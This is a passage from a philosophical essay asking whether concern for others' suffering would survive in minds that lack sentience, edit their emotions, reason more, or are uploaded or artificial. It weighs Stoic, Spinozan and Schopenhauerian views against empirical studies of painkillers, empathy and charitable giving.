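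Whether this excludes zombies depends on what awareness is. If awareness must be phenomenally conscious, a zombie can never benefit from anything. But if awareness only requires having information and being able to use it in thought and action, a zombie that hears about the stranger's recovery is as aware of it as anyone else. In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) similarly argues that mental states that may lack any phenomenal feel can contribute much to the basis of moral standing.

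### What an ethics without sentience would protect

Kammerer prefers strong illusionism but does not recommend indifference. He proposes an ethics that does without phenomenal consciousness. His main example is based on desires, though he also mentions a Kantian ethics based on reasons. On the desire-based version, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes very intensely, not because of how it feels.

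This would protect most of the beings that people now want to protect. The man in the ward wants his pain to stop more than he wants almost anything else, so Anna would have the same reason as before to get him a better drug. It would also protect Vulcans. The octopuses' preference for one chamber over another would be direct evidence of what they want, and people could take it into account without first finding out whether octopuses feel anything. The animal-welfare scientist Marian Dawkins already recommends relying on animals' desires while scientists know so little about consciousness, whereas Kammerer would rely on them permanently.

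Without phenomenal consciousness, there would be no sharp line between beings that matter and beings that do not, and Kammerer advises against looking for a new one. Desires come in many forms and degrees. On some views even a bacterium values some conditions over others, while a person can love something and also want to go on loving it. Kammerer thinks such differences should affect how much a desire counts. Conscious beings that want nothing, such as the blob on the ocean floor, would probably lose whatever moral status they had.

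Under a desire-based ethics, unconscious pain might matter more than it does now. Few people care whether an anaesthetised patient's brain goes on processing damage during surgery. But if some of that processing amounted to wanting the operation to stop, that desire would have to count.

A harder case is somebody so depressed that she feels terrible but no longer wants anything, not even to feel better. If only unfulfilled desires are bad, it is difficult to say what is wrong with her condition. A desire theorist can answer that feeling terrible includes disliking how one feels, and that disliking a state includes wanting it to end. Parfit would reject the second claim, because he distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to have it, and thinks the dislike is what makes agony bad. If some people can feel awful without wanting the feeling to end, a desire-based ethics would leave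 out their suffering.

Desires probably do not avoid the problems Kammerer finds with consciousness either. He says we can define a desire by what it does, so there is a fact about which creatures have desires, even if we do not always know it. But whether the bacterium has desires depends on which definition we use, and if desire can be a matter of degree, perhaps consciousness can be too. People may also be confident that desires matter partly because of how it feels to want something badly. It is unclear how much of that confidence would remain under the concept of desire Kammerer insists on, which has no phenomenal element.

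Carruthers, who also thinks consciousness cannot settle which animals matter, believes that people who care about animals can go on caring exactly as before, but Kammerer disagrees. Many people care about an animal's pain because they know how bad their own is and infer that the animal's must be bad too. If Kammerer is right about introspection, they need another reason to care.

This affects whether concern would fade as well as whether it is justified. As with debunking, whether Anna's concern would fade depends on which belief it rests on. If she became a strong illusionist, she would stop believing that the man's pain has a terrible phenomenal feel, but she would still believe that he is desperate for it to stop. Many people who want to relieve pain have probably never asked whether they care about the feel or the desperation, because the two usually occur together.

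## What control over one's own pain and emotion does to concern for others

According to premise (3) of the six-step argument, concern also weakens when minds gain control over their emotions. With such control, Anna could keep all her beliefs about the man in the burns ward and reduce only the distress she feels when she watches him. Some philosophers have thought that a fully rational person would feel little or none of that distress but would still help.

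### Helping without pity

The Stoics, a philosophical school that began in Athens around 300 BC, taught that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They thought it sensible to avoid pain but denied that pain is strictly bad. They defined pity as distress at someone's undeserved misfortune and held that anyone who feels distress is judging that something bad has happened. Since they thought this judgement false, they concluded that a perfectly wise person would not feel pity.

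In *On Mercy*, the Roman Stoic Seneca describes a person in control of his emotions who calmly gives money to the poor and reaches out a hand to the shipwrecked. Seneca thinks that sorrow clouds the mind and makes people worse at finding remedies. Epictetus, a later Stoic, advised his students to groan along with a grieving person if necessary, but not inwardly.

It is debatable whether this counts as wanting to relieve suffering for its own sake. A Stoic nurse would give the man morphine because relieving pain is the appropriate thing to do, and she would care most about acting well. Anna can be as calm as the Stoics without accepting their doctrine, since she can think his agony is terrible and still see no use in wincing at it.

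Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, reached a similar view of pity in his *Ethics*. He defined pity as sadness at harm to someone we imagine to be like ourselves, and he thought all sadness bad in itself because it reduces a person's power to act. Pity makes people try to free others from misery, but someone guided by reason already wants to do that, so Spinoza held that pity is useless to her. He added that people who are easily moved to pity often do things they later regret, partly because false tears deceive them.

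Spinoza did not advise people to give up pity if they had nothing to replace it with. He called people inhuman if neither reason nor pity moved them to help others. On his view, Anna should not delete her pity until she is sure that reason will make her help others without it.

Spinoza's own reasons for helping others were narrow. He thought that rational people want for others the good they want for themselves, largely because nothing is more useful to people than others who share their nature and live by reason. He accepted that animals have feelings, but thought people could use them as they pleased because animals differ from us in nature. Anna no longer shares much of the man's nature and needs nothing from him, so if she reasoned as Spinoza did about animals, she might exclude him from her concern.

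The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that reason could not replace compassion. In *On the Basis of Morality*, he traces human conduct to egoism, malice and compassion, and argues that only compassion gives an action moral worth. Through compassion, another's suffering moves a person directly, as her own suffering normally does. He extended compassion to animals and criticised Kant for leaving them out. If Schopenhauer is right, then if Anna lacked compassion, she might still help the man, but not for his sake.

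Schopenhauer thought that good people sometimes act well without feeling compassion at the time. He compared principles to a reservoir that stores what compassion has supplied, for use when the feeling is absent. But it is unclear how long those principles would last in someone who had stopped feeling compassion altogether.

Friedrich Nietzsche asked whether people should want to abolish suffering. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he credits the discipline of great suffering with everything that has raised humanity. In *The Gay Science*, he complains that people who pity others rarely know what a misfortune means in the sufferer's life, and may rush to remove something the sufferer needs. He is challenging the value of relieving suffering, not predicting that rational people will lose interest in relieving it. His argument is a fair warning against removing every hardship, but it gives no reason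 to withhold morphine while a nurse changes a patient's dressings, unless the pain does the patient good.

The disagreement between Schopenhauer and the Stoics is partly about psychology. If people keep helping others because they feel for them, dulling that feeling should make them help less. Psychologists have tested something close to this with painkillers.

### Acetaminophen and other people's pain

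Ohio State University's *When you take acetaminophen, you don’t feel others’ pain as much* (2016) describes two experiments by the psychologists Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way on acetaminophen (paracetamol), the main ingredient in Tylenol. In the first, half of 80 students drank a solution containing 1,000 mg of the drug and the other half drank a placebo. An hour later they read eight short stories about people in pain, such as a person with a knife cut down to the bone and another whose father had died. Students who had taken the drug rated the pain as less severe.

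In the second experiment, 114 students heard four two-second blasts of white noise, at 75 to 105 decibels, and rated how unpleasant the noise was for them and how unpleasant it would be for another participant. The drug lowered both ratings. The students also watched an online game in which two players appeared to exclude a third, and those who had taken the drug thought the excluded player was less hurt.

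In *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, a commentary on the study, Tully and Petrinovic (2016) add that the drug reduced personal distress and empathic concern. It had a moderately strong effect on how the students felt about another person's pain, but only a small effect on how much pain they thought the person was in. The students' own experience of the noise statistically explained their weaker reaction to someone else hearing it, but not their weaker reaction to the excluded player. So the drug probably did more than reduce the students' own pain.

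*A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019), a later analysis of data from the same 114 students, reports a similar pattern in their responses to four happy stories, including one about a marriage proposal and one about a single mother's pay rise. The drug reduced the students' pleasure in the stories and their warmth and compassion towards the characters. It did not significantly change how happy they judged the characters to be. If acetaminophen blunts emotional reactions in general, we can infer little from these results about what would happen if Anna switched off her pain and left her other feelings alone.

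All of these results concern feelings and judgements. A student who temporarily feels less compassionate might still help someone in pain as much as before, so researchers also need to measure helping.

### Paying in effort to spare someone shocks

Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) measured costly helping in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*. Each of their 90 participants was paired with a second person who was secretly working for the researchers. A rigged draw always assigned the participant to make decisions and the accomplice to receive electric shocks.

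Half of the participants took an inert pill. A medical student posing as the study's doctor told them it was a powerful painkiller. To make the pill seem to work, the researchers then gave these participants moderately painful shocks while implying that the participants had earlier rated the same shocks as very painful. The other 45 participants took no pill and waited the same length of time.

Everyone then made 75 choices. They could rest, and the other person would receive six shocks, or they could squeeze a handgrip to spare that person one to five of them. The squeeze required 30 to 70 percent of the participant's maximum strength. If they squeezed but missed the target, the other person would get ten shocks. Nobody received any shocks during this task, but participants believed that their choices had painful consequences.

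Participants who took the placebo later remembered their own shocks as less painful, by about 0.57 standard deviations. But the placebo had little effect on helping. The placebo group chose to help significantly less often only when the effort would spare the other person a single shock. When it would spare five, the two groups behaved almost identically. The difference in how the groups responded to the number of shocks accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in choices. When they did choose to help, the placebo group squeezed slightly less hard, averaging 0.43 on the researchers' measure of force against 0.44 in the control group, but only one of two statistical methods detected this difference.

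The researchers had expected the pill to reduce empathy as well, as similar pills had in earlier experiments. But the groups did not differ significantly in how painful they thought the other person's shocks were, or in how unpleasant they found watching them. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 in previous studies. The article's title is accurate, but the experiment does not show that the painkiller made people less helpful by making them less empathetic.

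Hartmann and colleagues found some support for that explanation when they compared individuals. People who rated their own shocks as less painful also found the other person's shocks less unpleasant to watch, and people who found them less unpleasant helped less. But overall, how well the placebo worked on someone was not significantly related to how much that person helped. Some people may also simply give low ratings to all pain, including their own.

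One result here fits Schopenhauer's view. Participants who found the other person's pain more unpleasant to watch tended to help more, whereas their estimates of how much it hurt had almost no relationship with helping. The first correlation was weak, at 0.22, and the researchers had not planned to test it.

The Stoics, however, could point to the choices with more at stake. The researchers suggest that when people can spare someone a lot of pain, they feel a moral obligation so strong that the pill has little effect on what they do. That would fit the idea that principles take over when feelings are weak, but the researchers have yet to test their explanation. Almost everyone may also be willing to squeeze a handgrip to prevent five shocks, in which case the task could not have revealed much of a difference.

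### A numbed hand and a blocked receptor

A placebo can also target one part of the body. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues applied a gel to the right hands of 45 people and told them it was a strong local anaesthetic. The participants then looked at pictures of everyday accidents to other people's left or right hands. If people understand an injury by simulating it in the same part of their own body, they should have reacted less to injured right hands.

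They did not, either in their ratings or in the brain activity the researchers had predicted. Exploratory analyses suggested that the placebo had a general effect on empathy, but the experiment had no comparison group without a placebo. If the main result is right, reacting to another person's injured hand does not depend on being able to feel pain in one's own, so Anna's lack of a body that can burn may be less of an obstacle to empathy than it seems.

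Another weakness of placebo studies is that people who believe they have taken a painkiller may also have beliefs about how it ought to affect them. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this by telling 35 volunteers that their pills were contrast agents for a brain scan. The volunteers took a placebo in one session and naltrexone, which blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain, in the other. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would make the volunteers' own pain worse and increase their empathy.

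Naltrexone had the opposite effect. Volunteers who took it rated their own shocks as less painful, by 0.43 standard deviations, and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else apparently receive shocks, by 0.36. Neither their estimates of the other person's pain nor the time they could keep a hand in cold water changed significantly. An unexpected result in 35 people needs replication, and it is hard to say what it reveals about opioids. But it fits the acetaminophen studies in one way. When a drug reduces people's own pain, they also seem less upset by other people's pain, while their judgement of how much others are hurting changes less.

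None of these experiments lasted longer than a few sessions. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023) studied regular use in *A pill as a quick solution*, a survey of 940 adults, mostly young Austrians and Germans. How often people took painkillers had no significant relationship with their empathy or their attitudes to helping. People who were quick to reach for a pill, whatever the reason, scored lower on helping and empathic concern, but the correlations were small (−0.16 and −0.12). A casual attitude to pills could also be a sign of some other trait. The average respondent took a painkiller only about once every two weeks, so the survey provides little evidence about heavy users.

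### People born without pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They are more like an Anna who has permanently switched off her pain than students who have taken Tylenol are. Researchers have asked whether people with this condition recognise pain in others.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) reports that patients rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a facial expression. But when they watched videos of painful accidents in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, their ratings were lower on average and varied more, and they had weaker aversive reactions. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but there was no such relationship in the comparison group.

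So people can recognise suffering without having felt physical pain, but they may miss it when the sufferer does not show it. If Anna had never felt pain, she would probably still understand the man in the ward as long as she could see his face. She might badly underestimate his pain if he were too heavily sedated to grimace, and she might make the same mistake with an animal that hides its injuries. These mistakes are failures of knowledge, and someone who already wanted to relieve suffering could correct them, for instance by asking a nurse.

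Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* describes a later brain-imaging study by the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues, who showed patients pictures of a finger caught in a pair of shears and of a man's face twisted in pain. Two brain regions that respond to a person's own pain were active in both the patients and the comparison group, although Danziger had expected a huge difference between them. Regions along the midline of the brain were also very active in patients with high empathy scores, but not in the comparison group. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suggest that patients imagine the other person's emotional perspective to make up for being unable to simulate the sensation. Danziger thinks they may be drawing on emotional pain of their own.

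Brain activity alone does not show that the patients felt anything like pain, since one region can have many functions. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that temporarily relieving people's pain by hypnosis reduced their brain responses to pain in others, whereas people who have never felt pain respond fairly normally. The study raises the possibility that the patients' brains developed differently. If so, losing pain suddenly might have effects that growing up without it does not.

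### Jo Cameron

Most people with congenital insensitivity to pain can still be afraid or heartbroken. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain, also has very little fear or anxiety. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. Doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned herself without realising it until she smelled her flesh. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had not panicked even in a recent road accident. The researchers traced her condition to two genetic changes that slow the breakdown of anandamide, a natural substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis.

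They do not report testing her empathy. The best evidence about it is a profile by the *New Yorker* journalist Ariel Levy. In *A world without pain*, the forum user patience_limited quotes Levy's account, in which she cries easily at sad stories, gets indignant about politicians and goes on protest marches. When something bad happens, she doesn't dwell on it but immediately looks for a way to improve things. She told Levy that she knows people are in pain "because you can see it". According to another passage, in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, she did not realise that she was unusual until she was 65. She had never thought people silly for crying, and assumed that they had hurt themselves more than she had.

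This is one person's account of herself to a journalist, and she may be kinder than most people for reasons unrelated to her genes. But it is enough to show that someone who feels almost no pain or fear need not be indifferent to other people's. Apart from the fact that she cries, her temperament is close to what Seneca recommended.

Cameron did not choose her condition and cannot adjust it, but others may eventually be able to choose something similar. The Diena.lt news report *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, from Lithuania, quotes James Cox, a geneticist who studied her, as saying that human biology will eventually be re-engineered to relieve pain. He thinks gene therapy for pain is possible in theory, and asks where people should draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital warning system.

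### From an afternoon to a lifetime

The laboratory studies are weak evidence about anyone who made such a choice for life. Their participants had a dulled reaction for only an hour or two, too little time to learn another way of noticing that someone needs help, whereas the patients in Danziger's study had had their whole lives to learn one.

The students also had no particular reason to correct for the drug, since nobody told them whether they had taken it or how it might affect their sympathies. Anna, by contrast, knows exactly what she has turned down. If she has thought about it and decided that other people's pain matters, she can compensate for her calm as she would for poor eyesight, by relying on something else. She could ask the nurse for the man's pain scores, or even arrange a monthly payment to the ward before she touched the controls. The experiments compared average reactions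 among people with all sorts of views, so they did not test whether people with settled principles compensate in this way.

Relieving someone's pain is also different from dulling the feelings of someone who is comfortable. Tully and Petrinovic point out that the acetaminophen study used healthy volunteers who were not in pain. They expect that treating real pain would more often increase empathy, because pain and stress generally make people less likely to empathise. They cite a study in which nursing-home residents in pain became more socially engaged after taking acetaminophen. If Anna had spent years with a bad back before she moved onto a computer, switching off the pain might leave her with more attention for others.

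However, some of these differences could make Anna less likely to help. She can eliminate a feeling that a pill only slightly reduces. If a slight reduction has a small effect on helping, eliminating the feeling might have a large one. Principles may also need occasional support from the feelings they came from, as Schopenhauer's reservoir suggests. Anna might then help reliably for a year before gradually stopping, which an afternoon-long experiment would not detect.

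The evidence from people born without pain may be too encouraging for a similar reason. They grew up among people who cried out when hurt and could explain what was wrong, which may be why they know so well which injuries are painful. Anna can draw on her own memories of pain. A mind that had never felt pain, and knew only others like itself, would have neither source of knowledge.

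## Whether people who reason more care less

According to step (4) of the six-step argument, concern for suffering will tend to fade among more rational minds. Nobody can yet study a mind like Anna's, but researchers can compare people who reason more with people who reason less, and they can prompt people to think harder before deciding whether to help. If reasoning reduces concern, these studies should show some sign of it.

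### Two predictions

One prediction is that deliberation weakens sympathy. Many psychologists distinguish quick, emotional responses from slow, calculating ones. On this view, Anna feels sorry for the man in the burns ward before she has thought about him. Then she reflects that he is one patient among thousands, that her money might do more good elsewhere, and that somebody else may already be paying for his drugs. These thoughts weaken her sympathy for him without giving her an equally strong sympathy for anyone else.

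The opposite prediction is that reasoning widens concern. Peter Singer, who also used evolution to argue against partiality, made the case in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who have to justify their conduct to others must offer reasons that an impartial listener could accept, because "it benefits me" persuades nobody else. Someone who admits that her own interests count for no more than her neighbour's will find it hard to explain why her neighbour's should count for more than a foreigner's, or an animal's. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot know where they will end up. The psychologist Steven Pinker borrowed the image in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where an "escalator of reason" is one of his explanations for a long decline in violence. A follower of Hume would point out that reasoning of this kind widens concern only in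 people who already want to justify themselves to others.

Paul Bloom, another psychologist, thinks feeling interferes with reasoning. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person, usually someone nearby or similar to oneself, and leaves everyone else in the dark. He means affective empathy, and he wants people to keep their compassion and let reasoning direct it. So Bloom would not mind if Anna got rid of her wince, provided she still wanted to help.

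Bloom also complains that empathy is insensitive to numbers, and there is some evidence for this. In an experiment in *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014), 208 Swedish students read about a hungry seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both. Those who read about one child said they would give 37.7 kronor on average, while those who read about both said they would give the pair 26.3 and felt less positive about giving. When other students gave real money, the gap was smaller (24.5 kronor against 21.5) and significant only on a one-sided test. A person who noticed this pattern in herself could correct it by giving more to the pair or less to the single child.

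### Thinking about Rokia

The best-known evidence that thinking reduces sympathy comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about a girl named Rokia and saw her picture. Others read statistics, such as that food shortages affected three million children in Malawi.

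In the first study, half of the 121 participants also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson lowered the average donation to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while the average donation in response to the statistics went from $1.17 to $1.26. People became more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. In another study, people gave Rokia an average of $2.38 when they read only about her and $1.43 when they also read the statistics.

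The most direct test of reasoning was a study of 165 people who were not told about any bias. Before reading the appeal, some solved arithmetic problems, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia an average of $1.19, compared with $2.34 from those who had written about their feelings. The exercises made no significant difference to how much people gave when the appeal used statistics instead.

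Small and colleagues wrote that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," but they thought this simple reading was probably wrong. They expected deliberation to increase generosity towards people who arouse little sympathy, such as foreigners. They cite an experiment in which participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidised treatment. While doing another task at the same time, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their infection. When they could concentrate, liberals helped those patients as much as the others, but conservatives still gave them less help.

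The lesson about victims also may not have made anyone less sympathetic, since it had no significant effect on how upset or touched people said they were. They may have felt just as sorry for Rokia but stopped treating that feeling as a good guide to how much to give.

### What replications found

Later studies have weakened the case considerably. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, published by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as a failure. Maier and colleagues found no tendency to favour an identifiable victim. They estimated the effect at zero, with a margin of error that excluded anything above 0.3 percent of the variation in responses. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans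 and did not find the effect either. Thinking can't reduce the extra money people give to Rokia if they don't give her extra in the first place.

*Thinking, good and bad?* (Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result from 245 students in Israel and 655 people, mostly students, in Sweden. Participants read about either one child with cancer or eight, and said how much they would donate if they won a raffle prize worth about $30. Some received no further instructions, some had to rely on "rational considerations only", and some had to rate how much four considerations should count, including their own empathy and the number of children.

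In Israel, deliberation of either kind reduced the average offer to the single child from 65 shekels to 47. In Sweden, it reduced the share of people willing to give to that child from 78 to 68 percent, but the fall in the average amount was not significant. Offers to the eight children rose slightly in both countries, though not significantly.

Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation lowered people's overall willingness to help, but their figures better support a milder conclusion. Across the two appeals, Israelis offered an average of about 52 shekels without instructions to deliberate and 49 with them, and Swedes offered about 126 kronor and 122. Deliberation had no significant overall effect on the amount in either country. Participants told to deliberate treated one child and eight children more alike, and gave about as much in total. This gives some support to Bloom's view of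 empathy, but very little to the idea that thinking makes people callous.

### Asking people what should count

Ramos, Grant and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of thinking in *Structured reflection increases intentions to reduce other people's health risks during COVID-19*. They asked some participants to rate how much certain considerations *should* influence a decision before they made it. The rest decided first and rated the considerations afterwards.

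In the first experiment, 6,188 people in seven countries imagined owning a small restaurant during a rise in infections. Of those who first rated the importance of infecting others and of losing income, 72 percent leaned towards halving the restaurant's capacity, compared with 65 percent of the control group. In a second experiment, the rating exercise made people less willing to attend a friend's birthday party with 50 guests.

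The third experiment tested ordinary deliberation separately from these ratings. In it, 2,420 Americans said whether they would cancel a large family Thanksgiving. One group first had to consider the decision carefully and come up with clear reasons for and against. Sixty percent of this group leaned towards cancelling, the same as in the control group, while 65 percent of those who rated the considerations did so. Telling people to think hard did not change how careful they were of others' health.

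These three decisions were imaginary, but the fourth experiment used real money. Each of 1,080 participants had a chance to win $100 and decided in advance how much to give to a vaccination campaign for refugees. People who first rated how much the refugees' health and their own finances should count pledged an average of $33.56, compared with $28.73 in the control group. The pledges were binding, but only one participant would win, so each was unlikely to have to give anything.

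The participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind. A typical question is what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. People with higher scores gave more, about $1.70 for each additional correct answer out of six. The rating exercise raised gifts by roughly $7 among people with low scores and had almost no effect among those with high scores. Ramos and colleagues suggest that more reflective people were already comparing the decision with their own standards.

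This is evidence against the cooling prediction, since the more reflective people gave more. It is weaker evidence that reflection makes people live up to their standards, because the gifts of those who rated the considerations first did not follow their ratings more closely than other participants' gifts did. They may have given more simply because the questions made them think about refugees for longer. Either way, the exercise drew on concern participants already had, since those who rated the considerations first did not differ significantly from the others in how much weight they thought the refugees deserved relative to themselves.

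### Effective altruists and organ donors

Another approach is to look at people who already do much more for strangers than most, and ask whether they are unusual in how they reason or in how they feel. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared three groups:

- 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the donations that do the most good;
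- 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, in every case a kidney and in a few cases something more;
- 176 members of the general public, as controls.

By their own account, the effective altruists donated an average of about 15.6 percent of their income, the organ donors 10.5 percent and the controls 3.7 percent. Both altruistic groups also volunteered more than the controls. In laboratory tasks, they shared more money with people they were not close to and more often picked the effective charity. They also thought better of someone who helped distant strangers when that help did more good than it would have done for a person closer to home.

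The effective altruists did better than the controls on the cognitive reflection test and on other problems where intuition misleads, and they reported enjoying hard thinking more. They were worse at identifying emotions in written statements, and scored slightly but not significantly lower on most other measures of empathy. The organ donors reported more empathic concern than the controls, more awareness of their own emotions and fewer psychopathic traits. They did worse than the controls on the cognitive reflection test but better on the other problems.

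Law and colleagues then combined several measures into one score for reasoning and another for empathy, and tested whether each predicted helping while holding the other constant. Both did for many of the outcomes. Among effective altruists and organ donors, people with higher scores on either measure chose effective charities more often. In all three groups, people with more empathy were also more willing to help regardless of closeness. Among the controls, empathy was generally the better predictor.

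These results count against the idea that good reasoners have to be cold. They weaken Bloom's argument less than they seem to, because the empathy score included empathic concern and the absence of psychopathic traits, which are closer to caring about people than to sharing their feelings. Bloom thinks people could do without affective empathy, but he would expect those who care more to help more.

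Another limitation is that the reasoning score may reflect how much people enjoy reasoning as much as how well they do it. The score relied partly on what people said about their own thinking, and it left out the cognitive reflection test, which fitted poorly with the other measures.

One finding supports the cooling prediction. Effective altruists and controls with higher reasoning scores gave away a smaller share of their income, and among effective altruists, higher scorers also volunteered less. Law and colleagues treat this as an exception and suggest that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money. They also raise the possibility that reasoning affects where people give more than how much. If so, someone could be excellent at choosing between charities and still give them very little. But giving money and time demands more of people than the other outcomes,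 so the exception is important, even though it relies on self-reports.

The altruists were also volunteers from unusual groups. The researchers recruited effective altruists through the movement's channels and Singer's Twitter account. A movement that praises careful reasoning will attract people who enjoy it, so their high scores do not show that reasoning made them generous. Generous people who dislike analysis may have joined other groups, such as churches. And because the study measured everything at one time, it cannot show whether better reasoning would make anyone more altruistic.

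### Children who give up meat

Some children decide to stop eating meat although their families eat it. Their concern seems to extend to animals without much encouragement. In *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), including Bloom, expected such children to score higher in cognitive reflection than others, and tested this in two groups.

The first group was 385 adults who recalled what they had eaten as children. Those who had chosen vegetarianism for themselves answered an average of 2.16 out of four reflection questions correctly, compared with 2.24 for those from vegetarian families and 2.29 for those who had eaten meat. The second group was 236 children aged 8 to 11, whose averages were 1.08, 1.11 and 0.93, in the same order. None of these differences was significant. Looking separately at the vegetarians who said that animal welfare was their main reason did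 not reveal a difference either. In the second group, they and the other children both averaged 1.04.

Feeling was a slightly better explanation. Adults who had chosen vegetarianism as children scored 77 out of 112 on empathy and compassion, while those who had eaten meat scored 71. Among participants who were still children, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

Reflection may still have something to do with concern for animals. Answers to the four questions were not very consistent with one another, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The adults were also grouped by whether they had been vegetarian as children, many years before they took the test, and more than half of the meat-eating group had since become vegetarian. Still, children do not seem to need to be unusually reflective to start worrying about animals, and those who reflect more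 do not seem to worry less.

### Reasoning with the feelings in place

Everyone in these studies had roughly ordinary human feelings, including the effective altruists, who scored slightly lower on empathy. They presumably already wanted to prevent suffering when they worked out which charity would prevent the most. Their example suggests that Anna could become a much better reasoner and keep her concern, as long as nothing else changed. It does not show what reasoning would do in a mind that had lost its sympathy or never had any.

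One exploratory result from Law and colleagues comes closer to that question. Among controls with high empathy scores, better reasoners cared more about whether their help was effective, but among those with low scores, better reasoners cared less. That fits Hume's view of reason. But this was one of 21 analyses the researchers ran without a firm prediction, and scoring low on a questionnaire is far from having no sympathy.

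The tests of reasoning also measure only epistemic rationality: whether people check their first answer, enjoy thinking, and change their minds when the evidence changes. They don't measure substantive rationality, so if Parfit is right that agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, a perfect score would not show that someone responds to that reason.

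## Whether uploaded and artificial minds would keep concern for suffering

Anna can delete her feelings, and whoever builds an artificial mind may decide what it cares about from the start. Neither was true of the people in the studies of reasoning. Moving a mind from neurons to silicon need not change what it wants, although premise (3) of the six-step argument lists a change of substrate among the things that weaken concern for suffering. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) thinks that a faithful digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, and might keep some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence. He adds that copying or enhancement could easily corrupt its values.

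Apart from such accidents, concern could disappear in three ways. Uploaded minds could edit it out of themselves, designers could build minds that never had it, or minds without it could outcompete minds that have it.

### Whether Anna would choose to stop caring

Anna has a reason to keep her concern, because without it she would be less likely to help the man in the burns ward. This is an example of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to get what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason to protect its ultimate goals from change. Suppose Anna expects to prevent a thousand hours of agony over the next century if she keeps caring, and none if she stops. She would not mind the difference after the edit, but she has to decide before it, while she still cares, and by those values a quieter mind is not nearly worth a thousand hours of agony.

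Better instrumental reasoning strengthens this protection, since a mind that plans well can foresee the effects of an edit. That counts against step (4), the prediction that concern will fade among more rational minds.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other people's trust, or because others care what its goals are. For instance, if a company would pay a fortune for a manager who couldn't be moved by pleas, Anna might, out of concern for the patients, sign her salary over to the burns ward and then delete that concern. Some agents also want to have particular motives; Bostrom's example is one that wants to be moved by compassion. Finally, storing and processing a goal takes resources, so an agent may discard one that is very unlikely ever to make a difference. Anna might discard her concern for this reason if she could be sure that nothing she did would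 ever affect anyone capable of suffering, but she can't be sure of that while there are still burns wards.

But goal-content integrity protects all of Anna's goals, including her wish for comfort. If she cares about the man only slightly and finds caring very unpleasant, deleting her concern may serve her present goals better. The argument also assumes that she knows what her goals are. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what they value. Sometimes people change their values knowingly, as when someone who does not much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

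In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala describes how small changes to a mind might add up to a large one. Someone has a bad day and adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so she adjusts it a little more. If each edit weakened Anna's concern for suffering by 5 percent, fourteen edits would remove more than half of it, although she might have refused to lose that much at once. A careful reasoner would ask where the series was heading and set a limit in advance, but someone who only wanted to feel better that evening might not.

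So self-editing mainly threatens concern that is already weak, and minds that can change themselves more easily than they can predict the results.

### Alarms that do not hurt

Anna might try to keep her concern and remove only the unpleasant feelings. A warning light could replace the pain she feels when her hardware is damaged, and a number on a screen showing how much the man is suffering could replace her wince. This will work only if a signal that does not hurt can still get her to act.

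Paul Brand, a missionary surgeon who treated people with leprosy in India, concluded that most of their ulcers, blindness and missing fingers resulted from a loss of sensation, because patients who felt no pain injured themselves without knowing it, according to Christianity Today. *The Agony of Reason*, by the philosophers Fulkerson and Cohen, cites Brand and later research to report that people who cannot suffer physically tend to ignore artificial warnings such as bells and flashing lights. They respond only when the signal is intense enough to make them suffer. Even then, they are strongly motivated to shut off the alarm rather than avoid the injury.

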